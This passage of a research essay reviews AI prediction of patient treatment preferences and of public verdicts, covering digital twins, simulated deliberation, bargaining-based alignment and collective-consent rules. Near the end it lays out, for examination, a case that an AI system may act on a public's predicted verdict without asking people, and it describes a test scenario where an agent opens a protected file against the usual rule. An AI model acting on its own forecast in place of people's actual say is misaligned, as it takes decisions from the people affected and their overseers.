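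By early 2026 the team had not finished a detailed prototype. Other researchers have tested related methods, but mostly on invented patients or different kinds of choice. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 could predict how 50 synthetic cancer patients would choose between pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with about 70% accuracy. In a separate test with only five examples, accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance.

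In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team got better results with kidney transplants. They gave GPT-4 up to five choices that each of 605 synthetic patients had made between kidneys, and it predicted a sixth. Accuracy rose from 75.5% with one example to 80.0% with five. GPT-4's average stated confidence was close to its accuracy, which is encouraging, but an average doesn't show whether it was less confident when it was wrong.

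The researchers had generated these patients from a statistical model of real patients' answers. That makes the test easier in one respect, because a synthetic patient weighs survival against waiting time by a fixed formula, with some random variation. A real patient may also consider things the formula leaves out, such as whether she can attend her daughter's wedding.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offers less encouraging evidence on a related question: whether language models can learn an individual's views about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Giving the models 20 of the person's earlier decisions produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose one patient, and 76% when they could remain undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict people's choices,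 but the language models failed to use it. The models received the examples in their prompts and were not fine-tuned, so the result doesn't show that Earp's method would fail.

NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports the highest figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The project, at the National University of Singapore, learns a person's priorities by asking about different scenarios. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants or how often a simple guess would have agreed with them, so the figure is hard to compare with the others. GPT-4 is an old model by now, and newer ones may do better. But nobody has yet shown that a language model can predict the choices of real incapacitated patients, and any check would have to be indirect.

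*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way to check such predictions. Researchers could ask people who are close to losing capacity for their preferences, then see whether a model using only earlier data predicts their answers. Some would later recover, and researchers could ask them again. This would be better than using synthetic patients, though someone who has survived a serious illness may no longer want what she wanted before it.

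### Right for the wrong reasons

Critics of the original version object that even a very accurate predictor would rely on the wrong kind of information. Knowing that a patient is an educated man of 70 may help predict that he would refuse antibiotics, but being one is not his reason for refusing them. MacKay similarly argued that most people's willingness to donate organs doesn't show what a particular silent person wanted.

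The personalised version is meant to answer this objection by using the patient's own words and decisions. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox replied that a language model still can't understand the patient's reasoning, and may instead reproduce views common in its general training data. Both later helped to build the Swiss prototype, so they evidently didn't think these problems made prediction worthless.

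Earp and colleagues answer that surrogates don't always need the reasons. If a family knows that a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, they can respect his wishes without knowing his reasons. Surrogates' low accuracy also suggests that most of them lack deep insight into the patient's reasoning. This seems right as a defence of using the prediction. But it also defends the original predictor, since a statistical correlation could identify the grandfather's preference just as well, and so it weakens the case for using the personal data.

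The philosopher Annoni raises a deeper objection, that respecting a patient's autonomy requires following something she decided through an act of her own, such as writing an advance directive (a document that records her wishes in case she loses capacity). Inclinations that a computer infers from her emails are not decisions, however accurate the inference. In Enoch's terms, a predictor may serve the patient's nonalienation but can't exercise her sovereignty. A husband's correct guess isn't her decision either, so the objection doesn't show that doctors should prefer his guess to a more accurate prediction.

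Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, avoid the dispute by proposing a different use for predictors. They argue that even if impersonal data can't support a substituted judgment, it may help doctors work out what is in a patient's best interests. This smaller claim is easier to defend, because someone deciding in a patient's interests already has to rely partly on what is good for people like her.

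### What the prediction should aim at

Even an accurate prediction can be wrong to follow, as with Enoch's patient who is terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues, who cite Enoch on this point, say they want to identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, not predict whatever she would say out of irrational fear or weakness of will.

This is probably the right aim for substituted judgment, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Every test described so far compares a prediction with a choice that someone made or would make. If a predictor recommended a transfusion for the man who fears needles, that would count as an error in such a test. To test whether a predictor tracks deeper values, researchers would need an independent way to find out what those values are. People could confirm them in a long interview while they still have capacity, but the interview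 would be better evidence than the prediction.

### Unhelpful or unnecessary

The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani thinks that personalised predictors fail even at the simpler task. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a prediction should both match what the patient would have chosen and rest on evidence of the patient's own values. A predictor can do both only if the patient's records contain something that bears on the decision. If they do, the family would do better to read it themselves. Otherwise, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing, and the answer may still sound just like the patient.

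She imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. In one version, Alice had told a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than such a life. A prediction that she would refuse life support is correct, but it leaves out that her remark was recent and part of a serious conversation. In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant, but the predictor still reports that she wants life support.

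In the most realistic version, the evidence is mixed. For years Alice wrote that withdrawing life support was a sin, as her church taught. Recently she told a friend that she had begun to doubt this, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to favour the old view because it appears more often. Earp and colleagues had suggested training more heavily on important sources, but that is hard to apply here because both views appear in private conversations with people close to her. If a developer knew which messages mattered most, they could show them to the family instead of using the model.

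Earp and colleagues mention studies in which language models are good at imitating survey respondents who have each given a long interview. Marchegiani replies that those models received the interviews as input and were not fine-tuned on years of messages.

Marchegiani proposes a "retriever" instead. It would search Alice's messages and show her family the relevant ones word for word, with dates and links, sorted into those for and against life support. The family and doctors would then decide what the messages meant. Marchegiani accepts that this would reduce Alice's privacy. A search for Alice's views on paralysis might show her husband that she was having an affair.

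Earp and colleagues think that a predictor could also give reasons that people can check. It might point to an email in which a man told a friend that he would never want to live like the friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. The email, if it exists, is useful evidence, but finding it is what a retriever would do, so the example supports Marchegiani's case.

The retriever still relies on some prediction. Marchegiani's sample results list Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and a remark that her faith was a big part of who she was as a sign that she may have wanted it. Neither is about life support. To sort them, the retriever has to assume what donors and believers tend to want, which is the kind of inference Marchegiani wanted to avoid. The advantage is that Alice's family can see the remark and reject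 how the retriever classified it.

Marchegiani's dilemma also leaves out evidence that is useful only in aggregate. Alice might have made hundreds of small choices about pain, risk and independence, each of which would tell a relative little on its own. The small neural network in *Who Gets the Kidney?* learned something from 20 choices. If a predictor could do the same with medical choices, it would be using evidence from Alice herself, and reading her choices directly would not be a good substitute for the prediction. The argument is therefore strongest against a model that gives an answer without showing whether it had any such evidence.

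### Asking people while they can answer

Many critics think the effort put into predicting patients' choices would be better spent on advance directives. Mertes compares a directive to a simple hammer that would do the job more efficiently. Funer and Hempeler argue that a deliberate statement of someone's wishes respects their autonomy better than even a very accurate prediction, and they want developers to use AI to help people plan their care. Marchegiani also considers directives the best option. MacKay makes the same argument about organ donation, that respect for autonomy requires asking people in advance when that is reasonably easy.

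Earp and colleagues reply that decades of encouraging people to write advance directives have had limited success. Most people don't write one, and those who do can't foresee every situation. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes end-of-life care more likely to match what patients want. The review is a good reason not to rely on directives alone, but it isn't evidence that a predictor would do better, because the same hospitals would have to find the prediction, interpret it and act on it.

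The two approaches could also work together. Ballantyne and Style suggest using a predictor to fill in a draft directive while the person still has capacity, for her to correct and approve. Her approval would turn the prediction into an actual decision, and her corrections would show developers where the predictor goes wrong. But people might sign the draft without reading it, much as they accept other defaults.

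### Advising a surrogate or replacing one

A predictor can advise the surrogate who decides for the patient, in which case its prediction is evidence and a person still has the authority to choose. It can also replace the surrogate, so that doctors treat the prediction as sufficient authority. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues described both options and called for more research before anyone chose between them. Since then, almost everyone who supports these systems has defended the advisory role.

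| Who | What they propose | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shalowitz and colleagues | Advising, replacing, or letting patients choose in advance | Left open |
| Rid and Wendler | Advising, in most cases | Surrogates and doctors |
| Starke and colleagues | Improving surrogates' decisions | Surrogates |
| Earp and colleagues | Advising, with use optional for families | Surrogates and the medical team |
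| Weissglass and colleagues | Supporting decisions about best interests | Whoever makes those decisions |
| Marchegiani | Retrieving the patient's own words | Next of kin with the doctors |
| Funer and Hempeler | Mainly helping people write directives | The patient, in advance |

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who works with Earp and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, holds the same view. He told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors could give a prediction some weight but need not follow it blindly.

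Surrogates seem to want this arrangement too. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but surrogates wanted to control how treatment decisions were made rather than have the patient's preferences determine them. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. These views are a little awkward for defenders of substituted judgment because they suggest that some surrogates would disregard an accurate prediction of what the patient wanted.

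Families may find a prediction hard to ignore. A daughter who wants to continue treatment may feel she has to justify herself if a computer gives an 80% chance that her father would refuse it. Earp and colleagues think this could be useful if it makes her ask whether she is following his wishes or her own. They would let families decline to see the prediction, and they want small trials that measure whether families feel pressure to follow it. One of their reviewers worried that surrogates might feel obliged to use even an optional predictor, and that its influence would be hard to measure once hospitals had adopted it widely.

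Earp and colleagues think patients with no surrogate might gain the most from prediction, since otherwise nobody would speak for their preferences. But for these patients, a prediction meant as advice also comes closest to replacing human judgment, because a doctor who has never met the patient and has no relative to ask has little basis for disagreeing with it. Earp and colleagues accept that such patients need extra safeguards.

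*Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that no predictor had entered clinical use 18 years after the first proposal. It attributes this to designers treating predictors as sophisticated copies of advance directives, which give a few general preferences and don't account for how decisions develop over time. In intensive care after a severe brain injury, for example, the prognosis may change from day to day, and a family needs help with the next decision as well as the final one.

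The remaining option from 2007 avoids part of the problem by letting people state in advance whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide for them. Someone who chose the predictor would have given actual consent to that way of deciding, even if she never considered the particular treatment. Her consent would be a much better basis for replacing a surrogate than the predictor's accuracy alone. But people would have to fill in a form before they lose capacity, and researchers proposed predictors because most people don't.

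## Predicting what a public would decide

A patient preference predictor estimates what one person would choose. A forecast of what a public would decide has to cover a whole population, including people who disagree with the majority, and requires a rule for combining their views into one decision. It also requires a clearer definition of what is being predicted, because "what the public would decide" can mean at least four things.

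### Four targets

Suppose a developer asks an AI system whether the residents of a malarial region would accept gene drive mosquitoes. The system could predict how they would answer a survey today. Many have probably never heard of gene drives, so some would make up an answer. It could instead predict the result of a referendum, which also depends on who votes and what the campaigns tell them. It could predict the verdict residents would reach after several days of hearing evidence and arguing about it, as the imagined forecast of 85% approval did. Or it could predict the agreement they would reach if they were perfectly informed and rational and had unlimited time to negotiate.

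The same resident might respond differently under each procedure. She might answer no in a survey because the idea frightens her, not vote on polling day, say yes after questioning the scientists for an afternoon, and demand a new clinic in return for her agreement in an ideal negotiation.

| Target | Who answers | Under what conditions | How to check the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers today | A sample of residents | As they are, without preparation | Run the survey |
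| A vote | Whoever turns out | After a campaign, with a binding result | Hold the vote |
| A verdict after deliberation | A panel that stands for the population | After hearing evidence and discussing it | Convene a panel |
| An ideal bargain | Nobody | Perfect information, full rationality, unlimited time | No direct check |

Nobody can hold the ideal negotiation, so a forecaster can check a prediction of its outcome only against what some theory of bargaining recommends. Predicting this outcome is also the approach most vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument, because the reasons that would persuade ideal bargainers may justify the decision directly.

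Adding up survey answers or votes is different from finding an agreement. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the common assumption that an AI system serving many people should maximise their combined preferences. They propose that the people affected negotiate and agree on standards for each kind of system, suited to its role. A combined total can be high because one group gains a great deal at another's expense, whereas people who have to agree will each want some benefit from the agreement.

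### Approximating an ideal bargain

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give the most developed proposal for aiming AI at the fourth target in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Contractualism is the view that people who value different things can work out what to do by asking what they would agree to under suitable conditions. Levine and colleagues propose *resource-rational contractualism*, in which AI systems aim at such agreements but use less demanding approximations when working out the ideal agreement would take too many resources.

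To define the ideal, they borrow a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each person *i*, let Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*) be how much that person gains from arrangement *x*, compared with having no agreement. The ideal arrangement is the one that makes the product of everyone's gains as large as possible:

Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Suppose two neighbours are choosing between two plans for a shared yard. The first gives them gains of 8 and 2, and the second gives them 5 and 4. The first has the larger total, 10 against 9, but the second has the larger product, 20 against 16. Multiplying the gains therefore favours plans that leave nobody with very little.

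The formula needs a condition that nobody loses, because multiplying two losses gives a positive number. Levine and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a contract, which self-interested people join only if each expects to do better than without it. That condition makes an ideal bargain much harder to reach than majority approval. If some of the 30,000 residents who would refuse the mosquitoes would be worse off by their own standards, the bargainers would have to offer them something or drop the plan.

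Levine and colleagues describe a range of methods, from expensive to cheap. At one end, the people affected actually negotiate, as a legislature or a citizens' assembly does. A cheaper method is "virtual bargaining", in which the AI system models each party's interests and simulates the negotiation. Cheaper still is to ask what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule. At the other end, the system just applies a rule that it has stored from earlier cases. For each decision, it should pick the method *m* with the highest expected value of

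(product of everyone's gains from the arrangement that *m* finds) − (cost of using *m*)

A detailed simulation is worth running when the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the effort of running it. A driver who reaches a "no entry" sign can follow the stored rule on most days, but has reason to think further when someone in the car is having a heart attack.

In this formula, consulting people is one of the more resource-intensive ways to find a good arrangement. Levine and colleagues think real negotiation is especially important in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. But the formula has no separate term for people's interest in having the final say, so a simulation that was accurate enough and used few enough resources would always rank above consulting them.

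The researchers tested part of the proposal on four language models, using 240 situations that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. Following the usual rule was best for everyone in half the cases, while in the other half everyone would benefit if the agent broke it. Models told to follow rules used little computation and did well on the first half but poorly on the second. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right on both, but produced the most text. Models told to choose a method first had results in between.

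These scores measure agreement with answers that the researchers wrote themselves. In the hard cases, the researchers counted the result of a virtual bargain as correct, so it isn't surprising that models told to simulate the bargain usually reached the same result. The researchers also assume that an owner who would consent to damage because it benefits her has thereby waived her property rights, which critics of hypothetical consent dispute. Pallikkathayil's colleague would reject that assumption, since he would lend his book but resents people taking it without asking.

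AI companies already give their models written standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as Levine and colleagues describe it, trains a model to criticise and revise its answers against a written constitution. In resource-rational contractualism, a written rule is a stored answer, used so that the bargain doesn't have to be worked out again. But a rule should be used this way only if it comes close to what the people affected would agree to, and a company can adopt a rule without checking whether it does. Levine and colleagues suggest taking rules from democratic processes and from the norms of local communities.

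A virtual bargain can be no better than its models of its participants, so the proposal depends on how well AI can predict what real people think.

### Standing in for one person

Researchers use language models as substitute survey respondents in two ways. In *silicon sampling*, the model answers as an invented person with certain characteristics, such as a woman in her thirties with a degree. A *digital twin* is a model set up to answer as a particular real person, using what that person has said or chosen before.

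Park, Zou and colleagues released the best-known study of digital twins, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, in 2024 and have since revised it using a newer model. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. The researchers gave each transcript to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to predict that person's answers to the survey questions that didn't overlap with the interview.

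People don't always give the same answer twice, so a perfect score is an unreasonable standard. Two weeks later, the participants answered the questions again and matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by this figure. A result of 1 means that the twin predicts a person's answers as well as that person's own answers from two weeks later do. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, give the results from an earlier version of the study as 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 for interviews plus survey answers, and 0.74 for demographic facts alone. In the revised version, the results are a little higher:

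| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

The right-hand column divides one average by another, which may differ slightly from averaging each person's ratio. It also makes the twins look better than they are, because guessing the most common answer to each question would score 0.75. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that score and people's own consistency a twin closes. Twins given the interview close half the gap, and twins given both the interview and survey answers close two-thirds. This is a real achievement, since twins given demographic facts close almost none of it.

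The twins failed to predict what people did with real money. Participants played five economic games in which they could, for instance, share cash with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, no better than guessing the average choice every time (0.28). The twins' choices were closer to what a purely self-interested player would do. When people support a policy in a survey, their answer has no direct consequences for them, so these results are a reason for caution about predicting decisions that people know will count.

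Other studies have found less individual detail in twins' predictions. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe an evaluation by Peng and colleagues in which twins with a full record of a person's earlier answers scored 0.748 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and twins with no information scored 0.734. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting personality scores often stayed close to what is typical of people in general, even when their average error was low. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that tests like these don't establish how much surveying of real people anyone could skip.

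A twin may also do worst on the questions that divide a society most. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a Taiwanese voter's answers to 28 election survey questions and had them predict the voter's answers to another 14. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the majority answer and 58.3% for an ordinary statistical model trained on other respondents. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the central division in its politics, the language models averaged only 23.3%. The question's 11-point scale makes an exact match hard, but the statistical model scored 56.1%. Ku and colleagues suspect that the language models hedged because safety training had made them cautious about a sensitive topic.

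People with unusual opinions are harder to predict, too. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built digital twins of Dutch survey panel members and compared the twins' answers with the members' later ones. The twins were most accurate for people with common answer patterns and least accurate for those with rare ones. Such twins would probably miss many of the people who would refuse something.

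### Matching the percentages but not the people

Even accurate predictions about individuals can misrepresent a population when combined. Suppose a model gives each of 100 residents a 60% chance of approving. Its best guess for each is "approves", and about 60 of these guesses will be right, but together they predict unanimous approval. A forecaster can avoid this particular mistake by adding up the probabilities instead, which gives an expected 60 approvals.

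Other distortions are harder to remove. In Park and colleagues' study, simulated people given only demographic facts gave answers that varied 70% as much as real people's. For those given interviews and survey data, the figure was 87%. The simulated people were also too consistent politically. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.38 among the best-informed simulated people, and 0.57 among those given only demographic facts. A simulated public would therefore contain too few people who hold, say, conservative views on crime and liberal ones on health care.

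Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure of this problem. Suppose half the people in a town trust the government and would accept a new vaccine, and the other half distrust the government and would refuse the vaccine. A simulation could get both percentages right but assign the two traits independently at random. A quarter of the simulated town would then trust the government and refuse the vaccine, although nobody in the real town does.

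Their measure, the *respondent coverage gap*, treats a person as a complete list of answers to 100 questions. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers. For each real person, the researchers find the most similar simulated person and record the distance. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the result reflects the real people who are hardest to match but ignores the most extreme few. Finally, they divide it by the same figure for real people and their most similar real neighbours:

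gap = (95th-percentile distance from a real person to the nearest simulated one) ÷ (95th-percentile distance from a real person to the nearest other real one)

A gap of 1 means that the simulated people cover the population about as well as another sample of real people would. A gap above 1 means that some real people have no good match among the simulated ones. Kumagae and Kaneko had six language models simulate American respondents to two surveys, in groups of 100 with the same demographic characteristics as a group of real respondents. They compared the models with two statistical methods. One drew each answer independently from the real distribution of answers to that question. The other, a Gaussian copula, also accounted for which answers tend to go together.

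| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A separate sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent sampling | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six models did worse than independent sampling, which ignores every connection between one answer and another. The statistical methods had an advantage, because they had the real answers of the people they were imitating. To see how much this mattered, the researchers corrected the models' answers so that the percentages for each question matched the real ones. On the World Values Survey, the gaps fell to between 1.13 and 1.15, slightly better than independent sampling but still clearly worse than the copula. Wrong percentages therefore explain only part of the gap.

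More computing helped a little. Some models matched or slightly outperformed independent sampling when the researchers used a stronger version, allowed more reasoning or included all of a simulated person's earlier answers, but none matched the copula. The results cover only the United States, and the researchers didn't test models trained specially for the task. In Park and colleagues' study, such training reduced several distortions more than interviews and survey answers alone did.

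### The Shin-Kori test

Predicting the verdict people would reach after deliberation is harder than predicting their survey answers, because the forecaster also has to predict how discussion would change their minds. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of prediction in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*.

The simulation put eight policy questions from national surveys to 640 invented South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. The main model, GPT-6-sol, was off by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. Nearly all of the invented citizens preferred flexible working hours to better-paid parental leave, compared with 61% of real respondents. Where the real surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons, wrong in 51 and tied in 10, which is about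 as accurate as guessing at random.

The researchers then turned to a real deliberation. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel at the start, then after members had received presentations and study materials, and finally after a three-day discussion. Among those who chose a side, support for resuming was 57.0%, then 59.3%, then 59.2%.

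For each of six models, Jang and colleagues created 498 simulated participants from the records of real people who had answered the first survey. They chose the records to match the panel's sex, age and initial opinions. Each simulated participant had the real person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not that person's opinion about the reactors. The simulated participants answered the survey, read short summaries of the arguments on both sides and answered again. Then they debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six.

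The researchers also ran two variations. In the *sealed monologue*, each simulated participant went through the same rounds but could see only its own earlier contributions. In the other variation, the researchers told each participant which side the real person had initially taken. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming, with one row for each model:

| Panel | Start | After reading | After debate | After sealed monologue | After debate, if told the real first answer |
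|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Model 2 | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| Model 3 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| Model 4 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Model 5 | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| Model 6 | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The simulated panels started anywhere from 29% to 89%, and all six ended with a majority for halting construction. A government that had relied on any of these simulations would have halted construction, when the real panel recommended resuming it.

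A much simpler method, surveying the real panel at the start and assuming that nobody would change sides, would have predicted 57.0%, which is 2.2 points below the final result. The closest simulated debate was 10.1 points off. An opening survey could be less reliable for other panels, since they may change their minds much more than this one did. The percentages also leave out people who had not chosen a side, so they don't show how many undecided members made up their minds.

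The sealed monologue, which removed discussion between the simulated participants, helps to explain what went wrong. The panels finished within nine points of where they had finished after debate, and within three points in four of the six models. If discussion were changing the participants' minds, removing it should have changed the results more. Most of the movement seems to come from the model producing more text about the question, whether or not the participants discuss it.

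Jang and colleagues had found much the same with the invented citizens. On most questions, groups whose members all started on one side finished close to groups whose members all started on the other. Yet the participants gave reasons, treated each other with respect and responded to one another more as the rounds went on. Groups where nobody changed sides scored about as well for quality as the others. A reader could easily have mistaken the transcripts for evidence of what a real public would conclude.

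Another experiment used a single argument against each participant's position and varied only its stated source. In every model, fewer participants changed sides when the argument was attributed to a fellow participant than when it had no named source. When the researchers presented it as something the participant itself had said earlier, between 81% and 93% changed sides. A real citizen who had argued for the reactors that morning would notice if she were told that a speech against them was her own.

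Five of the six panels rose above 50% when the simulated participants were told what the real people had first answered. But Jang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the simulated participants taking the side they had been given. If so, the simulation was largely repeating the answers from an earlier survey.

All six models correctly named the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked directly. To check whether prior knowledge of the outcome had affected the results, they repeated the test with an invented power station. None of the models' panels came more than two points closer to the real one.

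The test may understate how well models can predict a public's decisions. The simulated debate was much simpler than the real three-day event, which had experts, questions and moderators. Each simulated participant was based on only five facts about a real person, whereas Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Individual panel members' answers to the later surveys are not public, so nobody can check whether a particular person's change of mind was predictable. A simulation with better models and fuller records might do better, but nobody has yet shown that it can. Jang and colleagues argue against letting simulated participants stand in for a public in policy decisions. They think simulated debates may be more useful for bringing out arguments that real people can then consider.

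### From attitudes to a verdict

Even with a perfect forecast of every resident's opinion, a forecaster needs a rule for combining those opinions to predict what the public as a whole would accept, and different rules can give different verdicts. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical model of this step, which they call *collective consent*.

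In Dong and colleagues' model, each person ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. A rule then determines which options receive society's consent. All, some or none may receive it, and choosing among those that do is a separate decision. "Consent" here means a result calculated from what people report. In the terms used for patients and donors, those reports would be actual consent only if people really gave them.

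The simplest rule is an *approval threshold*, which passes an option if enough people accept it. A town might require 50% for a new bus route and 90% for something more dangerous. But a threshold doesn't account for who objects or how strongly. Thirty per cent of people might have mild, unrelated complaints, or they might all belong to one community that considers the option the worst available.

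Dong and colleagues therefore add a veto for minorities, based on an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. Roughly, a group with a certain share of the population may block the same share of the options, starting with those it likes least. A group of size *s* in a population of *n* can block an option if both of these are true:

1. Nobody in the group finds the option acceptable.
2. The share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it is greater than 1 − *s*/*n*.

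Suppose ten people are considering five options. Seven accept option A, and the other three reject it and rank it last. Option A passes a 50% threshold, but the three objectors can block it because they all prefer the other four options, which are 80% of the total and so exceed the required 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Two objectors would need to prefer more than 80% of the options to A, so they couldn't block it.

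This veto can let through options that hardly anyone wants, because the objectors may never agree on enough better alternatives. Dong and colleagues' preferred rule, the *approval-weighted veto core*, corrects this by comparing the objectors with the people who accept the option rather than with the whole population. A group of objectors can then block an option if its size, divided by the number of people who accept the option, is greater than the share of options that the group does not unanimously prefer to it. In the example, that share is 20%.

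| People who reject A and rank it last | People who accept A | 50% threshold | Minority veto | Approval-weighted veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Passes | Passes (80% is not above 90%) | Passes (11% is not above 20%) |
| 2 | 8 | Passes | Passes (80% is not above 80%) | Blocked (25% is above 20%) |
| 3 | 7 | Passes | Blocked (80% is above 70%) | Blocked (43% is above 20%) |

The choice of rule makes a practical difference. In one of Dong and colleagues' datasets, people judged 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical questions. In 50 sets, a majority threshold passed an answer that a minority could have blocked. In 52 sets, the basic minority veto passed an answer with less than 50% approval. The approval-weighted rule avoided both problems. It still passed some answers that had objectors when another answer had none, so they suggest adding a rule that removes options when a clearly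 better one exists.

A slightly uncomfortable result of the model is that whoever lists the options for the gene drive decision can create or remove a minority's veto by adding or merging alternatives. Suppose 85% of residents would accept the release, and the other 15% would reject it and rank it below everything else. If the only options are to release the mosquitoes or not, the objectors prefer half the options to the release, and under the basic veto they would need to be more than half the population to block it. If there are seven options, including a smaller trial, better bed nets and a vaccine campaign, the objectors prefer six of the seven, or about 86%. They can then block the release, because 86% is more than the 85% of residents who would accept it.

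The forecast of 85% approval also contains too little information to apply a minority veto. The forecaster has to know whether the objectors share the same objection and what they would prefer instead. Those answers depend on how each person's attitudes fit together, which simulated populations reproduce badly even when their percentages are right. Small mistakes can also change the result. In the example with ten people, a forecaster who wrongly counted one of the three objectors as accepting option A would have declared it acceptable under the basic veto.

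Sometimes the information doesn't determine the answer, and a language model may not detect this. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models questions about people's preferences, some of which had no answer. For example, someone who likes one item better than each of 20 others might or might not prefer it to all 20 together. The models nearly always chose the favourite item, usually without stating that this was an assumption. Similarly, a model given only residents' rankings of their options might fill in which ones they found acceptable, although the rankings don't contain that information.

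The four models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken. Giving the models the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped with some kinds of question, but on one kind it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the preferences settled the answer.

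## Whether the precedents extend to an AI acting for a society

If simulated publics improve, an AI system may one day forecast what a society would decide better than ministers or pollsters can now. Its defenders could then cite organ donation and emergency research as precedents for acting on the forecast:

1. Opt-out donation and emergency trials rightly act on people's predicted agreement, without asking them.
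2. An AI system can predict a public's agreement at least as well as these institutions predict the agreement of donors and patients.
3. An AI acting for a public is like these institutions in every way that matters.
4. Therefore, an AI system may act on a public's predicted verdict without asking.

Anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth.

### The case for letting it act

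The public decides very little directly. Nobody asks residents how long each traffic light should stay red or which streets the council should grit first. Officials guess what people would accept, often from the complaints of the few who write in. Asking everyone about everything is impossible, since a person who spent one minute on each of 1,000 decisions a day would need almost 17 hours. An AI system that had learned from thousands of long interviews might guess better than the officials.

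Some decisions also can't wait. Suppose a storm brings down power lines, and the grid operator has to cut off some districts within seconds to prevent a general blackout. An AI system could cut off the districts that residents would choose if they had time to talk, keeping power on for the hospital and people on home dialysis. Unlike a patient in cardiac arrest, the residents are conscious, but they can't answer in time either.

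Existing ways of asking people are also flawed, since few people come to public meetings. A forecast that covered those who stay at home might represent a city better. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, reject the argument that if majority voting gives only an imperfect picture of what people want, it should be replaced with an instrument that captures more detail. They recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern.

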